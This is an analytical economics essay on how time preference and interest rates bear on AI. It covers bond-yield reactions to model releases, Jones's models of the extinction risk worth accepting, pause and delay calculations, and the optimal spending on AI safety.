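Many things influence the level of rates, so it makes sense to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) does this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release.

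Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases when users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI. Around the other 13, yields fell less, and the change could easily have been due to chance. So yields fell on good news about AI progress, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. If release dates were unrelated to yields, a change as large as the one across all 30 releases would occur about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time in a window of 30. Both figures allow for the number of bonds tested. For the 17 good-news releases, the corresponding figures are 0.7 and 4 percent.

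Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that the average fall reflects a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or a world without scarcity. With η = 2, either drop lowers r by the same amount. Andrews and Farboodi also multiply by 30 releases, which gives a drop of 1.5 points in growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. The second figure is hard to believe because investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9 percent, which comes to more than half over 30 years, and then lose nearly all of that worry or hope while AI was advancing quickly. The prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds also moved by different proportions at long maturities, whereas a change in the chance that all money becomes worthless would have moved both by the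 same proportion.

Yields could also fall for other reasons while growth expectations rise. AI profits might go to wealthy people who save most of what they gain, which would increase demand for safe assets. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that growth makes US government debt safer, so investors accept a lower return on it. But the price of insurance against an American default shows no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this. Any explanation also has to fit the finding in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and fall around releases of closed ones.

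Company spending looks much more like a forecast of a boom. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending can be consistent with the bond market. In Wachter and Wachter's model, as described in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, people save heavily because they are unsure whether a boom will come, so interest rates rise only moderately.

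Two papers by the same economist pose the most serious challenge to inferring growth from interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that wealth will decide who controls the AI systems that replace workers. People race to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race. In his second paper, quoted by the financial news outlet Blockworks, the risk-free rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. In that model, the gains go to owners of risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer.

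If the second model is closer to the truth, the planner's 21 percent discount rate is wrong too, because the Ramsey rule with a single g assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. For people whose consumption doesn't grow, ηg is zero and the planner should discount extra goods at ρ, which is 1 percent. A dollar that reaches them in 20 years keeps 82 percent of its weight, compared with 1.5 percent for a dollar that reaches someone whose consumption has grown by 10 percent a year.

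## How time preference changes the extinction risk worth accepting

In economic models of AI, a planner who gives more weight to the future sometimes accepts less risk of extinction, as seems natural, but sometimes accepts more or the same amount. Jones's 2023 working paper, which the *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, has examples of all three.

### When ρ cancels

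In the simpler of Jones's two models, the planner decides how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries an extinction hazard h. Jones keeps the mathematics short by making all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity either dies on the spot or enjoys a constant, higher level of consumption forever, so expected welfare is

W = e^(-hT) · N · u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ.

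Running the AI for one more year costs h · N · u(c)/ρ in expected wellbeing, because with probability h everyone loses the whole future. It also raises everyone's consumption for good, which is worth g · c · u'(c) · N/ρ. Both expressions contain N/ρ, so population and time preference cancel, and the planner keeps going until

u(c) / (u'(c) · c) = g/h.

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. In Jones's calibration, v is 6 today.

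If growth under AI is 10 percent and the hazard is 1 percent, g/h is 10, and the planner runs the AI until v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, reaches 10. With η = 2, that takes 4.5 years, consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total risk of extinction is 4 percent. With η = 3, it takes 2.4 years and the risk is 2 percent. With η = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies is one in three. If the hazard is 2 percent, g/h is 5, which is below today's v, so the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of η.

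These answers are the same whether ρ is 0.1 percent or 5 percent. With η = 2, running the AI for 4.5 years raises expected wellbeing in every future year from 6 to about 6.08, after accounting for the risk of extinction, so a planner who cared only about the year 2030 would choose the same T as one who cared only about 3000.

Wealth matters much more than patience here. The planner starts the AI only if the annual hazard h is below g/v, which is 1.7 percent for someone at average American consumption. With η = 2, someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent, while someone who consumes twice as much has a v of 13 and would accept only up to 0.8 percent. For this reason, Jones expects people in poor countries to be more willing to take the gamble.

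Jones puts all the growth and risk in a single moment, but ρ also cancels if they arrive year by year, as long as consumption stays flat once the AI is off. Each extra year of AI then raises consumption permanently from that date and puts everything after that date at risk. The gain and the loss therefore cover the same years, and discounting scales both by the same proportion.

Ordinary economic growth brings ρ back. Houlden's 2024 forum post, also called *The AI Dilemma*, spreads the risk over time and adds 2 percent growth after the planner turns the AI off. In one of its calibrations the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With η = 1 the stopping rule in this version works out as

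v = (g − g₀)/h − g₀/ρ,

where g₀ is growth without AI. At a growth rate of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, a planner with ρ = 5 percent runs the AI for 16 years, one with ρ = 2 percent runs it for 10, and one with ρ = 1 percent doesn't run it at all. A year of AI gives every later generation the same boost, but extinction takes away lives that would have kept getting better, and the patient planner puts more weight on the best of them.

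Pure time preference affects the decision only when the gain is larger in some years than in others, relative to what extinction would take away in the same year. Gains and losses can both still stretch over the whole future, as they do in Jones's models.

### The risk cutoff for a singularity

In Jones's richer model, adopting AI is a yes-or-no choice, and the whole risk comes on the day of adoption. The risk cutoff is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the planner still adopts.

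The model also has births at rate b and deaths at rate m. Population growth effectively lowers the discount rate, so the planner's weight on a year of wellbeing per person falls at the rate R = ρ − b + m, which equals ρ when population is constant.

The cutoff is easiest to derive for an extreme case, an immediate singularity that makes consumption infinite. For η above 1, infinite consumption lifts utility only to its ceiling, ū. Set today's consumption to 1. With AI, everyone is at the ceiling from the first day, and welfare per person alive today is

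W(AI) = ū/R.

Without AI, utility starts below the ceiling by 1/(η − 1), and ordinary growth closes the gap at a yearly rate of (η − 1)g₀. Welfare is then

W(no AI) = ū/R − 1/((η − 1)(R + (η − 1)g₀)).

The planner is indifferent when (1 − cutoff) × W(AI) equals W(no AI). Since ū is v + 1/(η − 1), this gives

cutoff = 1/(1 + (η − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (η − 1)g₀/R).

With η = 2 and v = 6, the first fraction is 1/7. People today already have a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so the singularity can add at most a seventh of what they would have at the ceiling. The second fraction accounts for ordinary growth, which would move them toward the ceiling anyway. After 50 years of 2 percent growth, the singularity would add only 5 percent of the ceiling, and after 100 years, 2 percent. The cutoff is a weighted average of these yearly percentages, and R sets the weights. An impatient planner gives the most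 weight to the early years, when infinite wealth would add the most. If g₀ were zero, the percentage would be the same in every year and R would drop out, as in the simpler model.

The table gives the cutoff for this case and for AI that instead raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, using the same value of life.

| R | Singularity, η = 2 | 10 percent growth, η = 2 | 10 percent growth, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
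| 5 percent | 10 percent | 5.7 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 percent | 7.1 percent | 4.9 percent | 36 percent |
| 0.55 percent | 3.1 percent | 2.4 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.5 percent | 75 percent |

In the singularity case, a more patient planner accepts less extinction risk. If population is constant and η is 2, the planner accepts a risk of up to 6 percent with Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5 percent, but only up to 0.7 percent with Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent. But Stern also used η = 1, which puts no upper limit on utility. Infinite consumption then gives infinite utility, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer η above 1.

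The last column shows the opposite pattern. With η = 1, AI's lead over ordinary growth keeps widening, and a patient planner accepts more risk because she gives more weight to the years when that lead is widest. As R approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 80 percent. Whether caring about the future makes someone more cautious about AI therefore depends on her η.

With η = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff peaks when R is about 5 percent and falls to 5.1 percent at R = 10 percent. The risk is immediate, but faster growth takes time to make people richer, so a very impatient planner also sees little benefit in taking the risk.

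### Longer lives and the reversal

An AI that made people much richer would probably also cure some diseases. Jones supposes that it halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With η = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Markus' Academy, summarising Jones's 2023 lecture, describes the choice as one of lives against lives instead of lives against consumption. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does when people are already rich.

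Jones then lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If births are 1 percent a year, so that population is stable without AI, this means lowering ρ from 2 percent to 0.55 percent. The cutoffs for a singularity are:

| η | ρ = 2 percent, wealth only | ρ = 2 percent, mortality also halved | ρ = 0.55 percent, wealth only | ρ = 0.55 percent, mortality also halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93 percent | 95 percent | 91 percent | 99 percent |
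| 2 | 7.1 percent | 30 percent | 3.1 percent | 91 percent |
| 3 | 2.6 percent | 27 percent | 0.9 percent | 91 percent |

With η = 2, greater patience lowers the highest extinction risk a planner would accept from 7 to 3 percent if AI only makes people rich, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves mortality.

At ρ = 2 percent, the future is worth 54 years of today's wellbeing without AI and 78 with it, so the planner will accept an extinction risk of up to 30 percent. At ρ = 0.55 percent, the future without AI is worth 206 years. With AI, deaths fall to 0.5 percent a year while births stay at 1 percent, so the population grows by 0.5 percent a year forever. This growth lowers R to 0.05 percent and makes the future with AI worth 2,333 years, so the planner will accept even a 91 percent risk of extinction.

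Half of those 2,333 years' worth lies more than 1,386 years away, by which time the population would be about eight trillion, a thousand times today's. These future people account for far more of the result than the patients whom AI would save. At ρ = 0.5 percent the sum becomes infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones anticipated the complaint about fixed birth rates and answered it with another example. Suppose that a fixed *number* of people are born each year, that they all live equally long at a constant level of wellbeing, and that the planner doesn't discount. Doubling lifespans then doubles the eventual population, with no further growth after that. A utilitarian planner would still accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double lifespans.

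This defence works only in part. It shows that longer lives can justify a large risk without endless population growth, but 50 percent is a long way from 91 percent. The example also has no discounting, so it can't show what happens when ρ changes. Adding discounting and a singularity to it, and assuming that people already alive also get to live to 200, gives the middle row of this table. (The numbers are for η = 2.)

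| What happens to births | Cutoff at ρ = 2 percent | Cutoff at ρ = 0.55 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The birth rate stays at 1 percent of the population | 30 percent | 91 percent |
| The number of births stays the same | 35 percent | 45 percent |
| Births fall enough to keep population constant | 7 percent | 3 percent |

The reversal is much weaker in the middle row and disappears in the last, where people who live twice as long have half as many children. The planner adds up years of life regardless of whose they are, so she values a 200-year life no more than two 100-year lives. That is hard to reconcile with the intuition behind Jones's result, since most people who want a cure for cancer want it for themselves and their families and aren't thinking about population size.

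A planner who counts only people alive today comes closer to that intuition. Because she excludes births, R is ρ plus the death rate. At ρ = 1 percent her cutoff is 30 percent, the same as in Jones's main case, and at ρ = 0 it is 52 percent. No ρ of zero or more raises it to 91 percent. For a cutoff that high, the planner has to count people who are not yet born, and AI has to make their number grow for a very long time.

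Medicine is only one way to do that. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) points out that an AI powerful enough to double lifespans could presumably change the birth rate too, and that an extra birth counts the same as an avoided death in the formula. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, harsimony gets a cutoff of 52 percent from the ordinary sum. The cutoff falls to 36 percent if the planner values the logarithm of population, and to 8 percent if the value of each extra person declines faster still.

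The 36 percent figure depends on a questionable step. harsimony sets today's population to 1, which makes its logarithm zero, reasoning that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing. But the constant does matter when extinction is fixed at zero utility, for the same reason that Jones's constant ū matters. With eight billion people in the formula, η = 2 and ρ = 3 percent, the extra population growth raises the cutoff for a singularity only from 8.5 to 9.8 percent. So someone who values additional people, but values each one less as the population grows, has little reason to accept a much larger risk of extinction.

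Jones's result also depends on using the same ρ within a life and between generations. The draft of Jones's paper that Houlden's post describes uses separate rates, so a planner can treat all generations equally while respecting people's impatience about their own old age. In the 50 percent example, if people discount their own later years at 2 percent, living to 200 instead of 100 adds only 14 percent to the value of a life at birth. The cutoff then drops to 12 percent, even though the planner doesn't discount later generations.

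### Growiec and Prettner's lower cutoffs

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner give a planner the same yes-or-no choice but leave out the medical gains. In one scenario, AI either kills everyone as soon as it takes over or raises growth from 1.75 percent to between 5 and 40 percent. In another, AI is certain to bring the fast growth and then kill everyone T years later. The table shows what the planner would accept in return for 30 percent growth.

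| ρ | Immediate risk, η = 1 | Immediate risk, η = 1.5 | Earliest date for certain extinction, η = 1 | Earliest date for certain extinction, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 88 percent | 0.08 percent | 267 years | 3,567 years |
| 1 percent | 69 percent | 0.22 percent | 85 years | 613 years |
| 3 percent | 45 percent | 0.28 percent | 42 years | 196 years |
| 5 percent | 34 percent | 0.28 percent | 30 years | 118 years |

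The columns for η = 1 show how much timing matters. A planner who lowers ρ from 3 to 0.2 percent accepts almost twice the immediate risk, because the gains build up after the danger has passed. But if extinction is certain, she requires it to be six times as far away, because it then ends gains that have already begun.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their results show this for η = 1. But for η = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the accepted risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent as ρ falls from 3 to 0.2 percent. As in Jones's model, this happens because utility has a ceiling, and people would get close to it without AI.

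At η = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent, the planner is equally willing to accept a 0.28 percent chance that everyone dies today and the certainty that everyone dies in 196 years, because the discount factor over 196 years is e^(-0.03 × 196), or 0.0028. Anyone who finds certain extinction in 196 years much worse than a 0.28 percent chance of it today has a good reason to reject a ρ of 3 percent for decisions about extinction.

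Patience also makes the planner stricter about a hazard that continues year after year. In another scenario, the hazard rises with consumption until it levels off. With η = 1.5 and 30 percent growth, the highest level she accepts is 0.015 percent a year at ρ = 5 percent and 0.00016 percent at ρ = 0.2 percent.

The immediate risks accepted at η = 1.5 are far below Jones's cutoffs, even though Jones used more sharply curved utility. The difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the zero of utility at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which would put the minimum at $1 a year for someone who spends $47,000. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption with η = 1.5 and 47,000 with η = 2, both far more than anyone pays for safety. In Jones's calibration, it is worth six.

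A minimum of $1,000 a year is more plausible and raises the cutoff at η = 1.5 and ρ = 3 percent from 0.28 percent to about 9 percent. Using Jones's value of life instead raises it to 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10 to 25 percent. The planner would refuse any risk in that range with a cutoff of 0.28 percent, but would accept the lower ones with a cutoff of 16 percent. With Jones's value of life and ρ = 0.2 percent, the cutoff is about 4 percent, so the planner would refuse them all.

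## How the discount rate prices a delay or a pause

A planner who finds AI too dangerous today can adopt it later, once safety research has made it less likely to kill everyone. By waiting, she gives up some years of the better life that AI would bring, and the discount rate ρ determines how large a cut in extinction risk would make up for that loss.

Let a year of life after a successful adoption be worth 1, and a year of life while society waits be worth f. The one-time risk of extinction is p if society adopts AI now and q if it waits T years. Adopting now is worth (1 − p)/ρ. Waiting is worth

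f(1 − e^(-ρT))/ρ + e^(-ρT)(1 − q)/ρ,

where the first term covers the years of waiting and the second covers everything afterwards. Waiting is better if

p − q > (1 − p − f)(e^(ρT) − 1).

The left side is the cut in risk. On the right, 1 − p − f is the expected loss from each year of waiting, and e^(ρT) − 1 is the weight of the waiting years relative to all the years after them.

In Jones's calibration with η = 2, utility today is 6 out of a possible 7, so f is at least 6/7. With η = 1 and a 55-fold rise in consumption, f is 0.6. The table shows the cut in risk, in percentage points, that justifies a ten-year delay when the risk today is 10 percent.

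| ρ | f = 0.6 | f = 0.8 | f = 6/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 2 percent | 6.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 percent | no cut is enough | 6.5 | 2.8 |

Waiting can at most eliminate the risk, which limits how long a planner will wait. With f = 0.8, she would wait up to 14 years for a risk-free AI at ρ = 5 percent, 35 years at 2 percent, and 693 years at 0.1 percent.

If f is at least 1 − p, life without AI is at least as good as the gamble, so the planner loses nothing by waiting. Any cut in the risk therefore justifies waiting, whatever the discount rate ρ. With f = 6/7, this condition holds once the risk reaches about 14 percent.

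The formula assumes that AI delivers all its benefits on the first day, that wellbeing and population are otherwise constant, and that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Ordinary growth during the wait would raise f and reduce the loss from the delay. The formula also assumes that births replace deaths. A planner who counts only people alive today, the perspective Bostrom took in 2026, must add their death rate to ρ. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, f = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1 percent, the cut she needs rises from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points.

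### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied ρ = 0 to the settlement of other galaxies and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, but galaxies last for billions of years, so this is only a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

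Without discounting, a delay of T years removes a fraction T/L of a future that lasts L years, so a delay of 10 million years removes 1 percent of a billion-year future.

Discounting greatly shortens the delay that a reduction in risk can justify. If the years of waiting have negligible value compared with the future that follows, and the initial risk is small, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 0.01/ρ years, where ρ is the annual discount rate. That is ten years at a rate of 0.1 percent, six months at 2 percent and ten weeks at 5 percent. To accept a delay of 10 million years, a planner would need a discount rate of about one billionth a year.

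Even with ρ = 0, there are good reasons not to take the figure of 10 million years literally. An extinction hazard that nobody can remove shortens the expected future just as ρ does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below one in 870,000 per year. At that upper limit, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 8,700 years, unless settling space would protect people from such disasters. Humanity would also have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving a wait of 10 million years.

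Another objection is that the harm from a delay is often much more certain than the benefit. Putting off a cure for cancer by ten years would do obvious harm, while the cut in extinction risk might be little more than a guess. Some people conclude that even a planner who cares equally about all generations should use a small positive ρ, because forecasts get less reliable further into the future.

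But Parfit and Cowen's point about uncertainty applies here too, so doubt about whether a delay will make AI safer belongs in the estimate of q rather than in ρ. Even a small ρ reduces the value of future lives far more than is needed to allow for bad forecasts. A planner 10,000 years ago with a ρ of 0.5 percent would have valued today's eight billion people, together with a population of the same size continuing forever after them, at about a hundredth of a second of one person's life.

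Bostrom's preference for safety over speed also holds with less extreme numbers. At ρ = 0.1 percent, a one-percentage-point cut in risk still justifies years of delay. But his preference depends on the delay making AI safer and on the world being reasonably safe in the meantime.

### Adding a pause to Jones's model

Jones's planner, who decides how long to run a dangerous AI, could also pause before turning it on. Suppose that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, and that today's AI carries an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year. Safety research during the pause lowers that hazard by about 10 percent a year, so it falls to 0.6 percent after 5 years and 0.27 percent after 13. The planner chooses how long to pause and then how long to run the AI. With Jones's value of life, the best pauses are roughly:

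| ρ | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 12 years | 18 years |
| 2 percent | 24 years | 30 years |
| 0.1 percent | 79 years | 69 years |

A lower ρ lengthens the pause in both columns. Pausing for one more year delays the fast growth by a year but makes every later year of AI safer, and a more patient planner minds the delay less.

With η = 1 and ρ = 2 percent, the best choice without a pause is to turn on the AI immediately and run it for ten years, which is less than 1 percent better than never using it. A 24-year pause makes the future 28 percent more valuable than that choice does. With η = 2, the planner wouldn't run today's AI at any of these discount rates. At ρ = 2 percent, she would run AI after 30 years of research but not after five. Someone who tested only short pauses could easily conclude that pausing achieves nothing.

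These results depend heavily on the assumed 10 percent. At ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 1, the planner is counting on 79 years of steady progress to make AI about 2,700 times safer. If the research stalled after ten years, she would have little reason to wait much longer. Researchers may need advanced systems to study, so a full stop could slow them down. A pause by one firm may also achieve little if its rivals race ahead. Gan models slower development instead of a complete halt.

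### Waiting for evidence

A delay can also give society time to learn how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but that people may misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, and if a disaster happens, some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

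A stripped-down version shows where ρ comes in. Using the technology in one sector adds b to wellbeing each year. There is a probability μ that the technology is harmful. If it is, a disaster reveals this with a yearly chance λ, and with probability κ the sector can't switch back and loses d a year forever. Using the technology for another year is worthwhile if

b > μλκd/ρ.

The benefit lasts for a year, but the harm may last forever, so a lower ρ makes the planner more cautious. Suppose λ is 10 percent, κ is one half and d is four times b. At ρ = 5 percent, the planner adopts once she thinks the chance of harm is below 25 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent at ρ = 2 percent, and to 0.5 percent at ρ = 0.1 percent. If she starts at 50 percent and becomes more confident with each year that passes without a disaster, she waits 11 years at ρ = 5 percent, 22 years at 2 percent and 53 years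 at 0.1 percent.

Sectors where mistakes do little damage or are easy to undo pass the test earlier, so adoption is gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption if the harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity. In the simplified model, harm that grows at rate g has a present value of d/(ρ − g) instead of d/ρ. At ρ = 5 percent, growth of 2 percent makes that present value two-thirds larger.

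Waiting is worthwhile here because evidence arrives whether or not the sector uses the technology. If people could learn only by using it, the planner would have a reason to start earlier, at least on a small scale. Evidence about extinction risk has to come from tests and smaller accidents, because nobody would be left to learn from the disaster.

### When waiting is dangerous too

All of this assumes that society is safe while it waits, but it already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, and the longer it lives with such dangers, the more likely something is to go wrong. This is a state risk, which builds up with time spent at a level of technology, whereas a transition risk comes with each advance to a new level. *State vs. step risk*, a forum reference page, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk,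 since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029.

A state risk can make a patient planner want faster progress. Suppose that humanity faces a hazard h for as long as it goes without AI, that a successful AI would end the hazard, and that life is otherwise equally good either way. Never adopting is worth 1/(ρ + h) and adopting is worth (1 − p)/ρ, so the planner adopts if

p < h/(ρ + h).

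With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the planner accepts a one-time risk of up to 2 percent if ρ is 5 percent, 5 percent if ρ is 2 percent, and 50 percent if ρ is 0.1 percent. The hazard would take thousands of years to do most of its damage, and only a planner with a low ρ gives those years much weight.

Adding the same kind of hazard to the earlier example of a ten-year delay, with p = 10 percent and f = 0.8, gives the following required cuts in percentage points:

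| ρ | Safe while waiting | Hazard of 0.1 percent a year | Hazard of 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 2 percent | 2.2 | 3.2 | no cut is enough |
| 5 percent | 6.5 | 7.7 | no cut is enough |

The patient planner still accepts a delay for a smaller cut in risk than the other planners do. But a hazard of 0.1 percent a year makes the cut she requires ten times larger, and at 1 percent a year she would wait only for an AI that was almost perfectly safe.

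Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the general argument. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that the hazard depends only on A. The chance of surviving forever is e^(-X), where X is the sum of the hazards over all future time. If technology keeps advancing, it passes through every level once, so they can add up the hazards by level instead of by year:

X = ∫ h(A(t)) dt = ∫ h(A)/Ȧ dA.

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, and h(A)/Ȧ is the risk from passing through each level. If a dangerous stretch has a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and takes 50 years, it adds 0.05 to X. Crossing it twice as fast adds 0.025. The faster path has a smaller total, although people may think it is more dangerous because its yearly hazard rises sooner.

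This works only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero quickly enough. If X is infinite, extinction is eventually certain, and a temporary burst of progress can't prevent it. Permanent stagnation makes X infinite, because even a small hazard adds up without limit if it never falls.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides that concern for the *short* term can be a reason to slow technology down. An impatient planner may prefer to delay a dangerous period, even one she can't avoid, because she gives less weight to a later catastrophe. In the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a reader objects that speeding up may be a mistake if risk is low today and AI will bring a very high peak in risk. The height of that peak doesn't change the calculation if humanity has to go through it, but it matters a great deal if humanity can put it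 off for a long time or lower it by shifting resources to safety.

### How patience and wealth pay for safety

In the December 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard could fall because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. They suppose that a planner consumes a share x of what technology makes possible and gives up the rest to reduce the hazard. The hazard is proportional to A^α · x^β, so it rises as technology, A, improves and falls as the planner consumes a smaller share.

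The planner reduces x until a further 1 percent cut in consumption costs as much wellbeing as it saves. The cost is proportional to c^(1−η), and the saving to βhV, where V is the value of humanity's future. The hazard she tolerates is therefore

h = c^(1−η)/(βV).

The planner's patience affects the hazard she tolerates by changing V, the value of the future. With η above 1, V can't exceed 1/(ρ(η − 1)), so halving ρ roughly doubles this limit. Growth lowers the tolerated hazard by making extra consumption less valuable. Expected growth also raises V, which makes the planner more careful even before she is richer.

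In their example, ρ is 2 percent, η is 1.5, growth is 2 percent, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and rises for another 25 years, during which the planner gives up nothing for safety. The hazard then falls, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Halving ρ to 1 percent would make the planner start spending on safety roughly 20 years earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a richer society chooses policies much like those of a more patient one. The two give up similar shares, but in this example patience reduces the hazard far more than growth does, because better technology also brings new dangers. Once V is near its ceiling, halving ρ cuts the hazard at a given level of technology by 43 percent. Growth achieves the same reduction only once technology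 is 16 times as productive, which takes about 140 years at 2 percent a year.

Even a patient planner can't guarantee survival, however. If η is 1 or less, extinction is eventually certain in the model at any positive ρ, because the planner values extra consumption too much to let the hazard fall fast enough, even though V keeps growing.

Aschenbrenner's solo first draft of this argument tied risk to consumption. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. The joint paper addresses this objection by making risk depend directly on technology. But it still assumes a planner who responds sensibly to danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

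### Transition risk and a pause on AI alone

Much of the worry about AI concerns transition risk, such as the danger of switching on a new system that nobody fully understands. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard also depend on the speed of progress, in proportion to Ȧ^ζ. The risk per unit of progress is again the hazard divided by the speed, so it now varies with Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ = 1, as in Jones's models, speed doesn't affect the total risk, because doubling it doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years. If ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and so doubles the total risk.

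Faster progress can lower total risk even when ζ is above 1 if the planner responds with more safety spending. Once she has started that spending, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), which is 5 with the values above. But this generous limit assumes that one safety measure protects against every simultaneous experiment at no extra cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves point out that monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy does not.

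With both kinds of risk and ζ above 1, some intermediate speed is safest. Take a state risk of 0.1 percent a year and a transition risk that is also 0.1 percent a year at 2 percent growth and rises with the square of the growth rate. A tenfold improvement in technology then carries these risks:

| Growth rate | Years needed | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 461 | 39 percent |
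| 2 percent | 115 | 21 percent |
| 10 percent | 23 | 45 percent |

The safest growth rate here is 2 percent. The state risk would have to be 25 times as high for 10 percent to be the safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the December 2025 version of their paper that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers total risk.

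A technological pause can be worthwhile if it lowers AI's own risk by more than the state risk it adds. Permanent stagnation eventually leads to extinction if any state risk remains, but a ten-year pause adds only ten years of that risk, or about 1 percentage point at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking the paper as an argument against technological pauses in general.

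Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up or slowing down everything at once, but a pause on AI leaves the rest of science running. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-run survival drops to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that, if transformative AI could come soon, several years of advancing safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable. The best pause for a patient planner would hold back the systems that might kill everyone while vaccines, monitoring and safety research carried on, since those also reduce the danger of waiting.

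## How much to spend on safety when later generations count

Society can also spend money to make AI safer. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much society should spend.

Set yearly income to 1. Society spends a share x of it on safety each year until the danger arrives, and consumes the rest. The one-time risk of extinction, p(x), falls as x rises. The planner picks the x that maximises

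u(1 − x) + (1 − p(x)) · V,

where V is the value today of what people would lose in an extinction. At the best x,

u'(1 − x) = −p'(x) · V.

The left side is the wellbeing people lose when a little more income goes to safety. The right side is the resulting fall in risk, multiplied by the value of what is at stake.

In Jones's baseline, the danger arrives in ten years and the risk without any safety spending is 1 percent. No amount of money can remove more than half of that. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable half, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. Jones again values a life at $10 million, which is 180 times yearly consumption. He scales the 180 down to 135 because a typical person will have lived a quarter of her remaining years by the time the danger arrives, and discounting at 1 percent a year for ten years brings V to 122. With η = 2, the condition becomes

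e^(6.93x) = 0.0347 · V · (1 − x)²,

and the solution is x = 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

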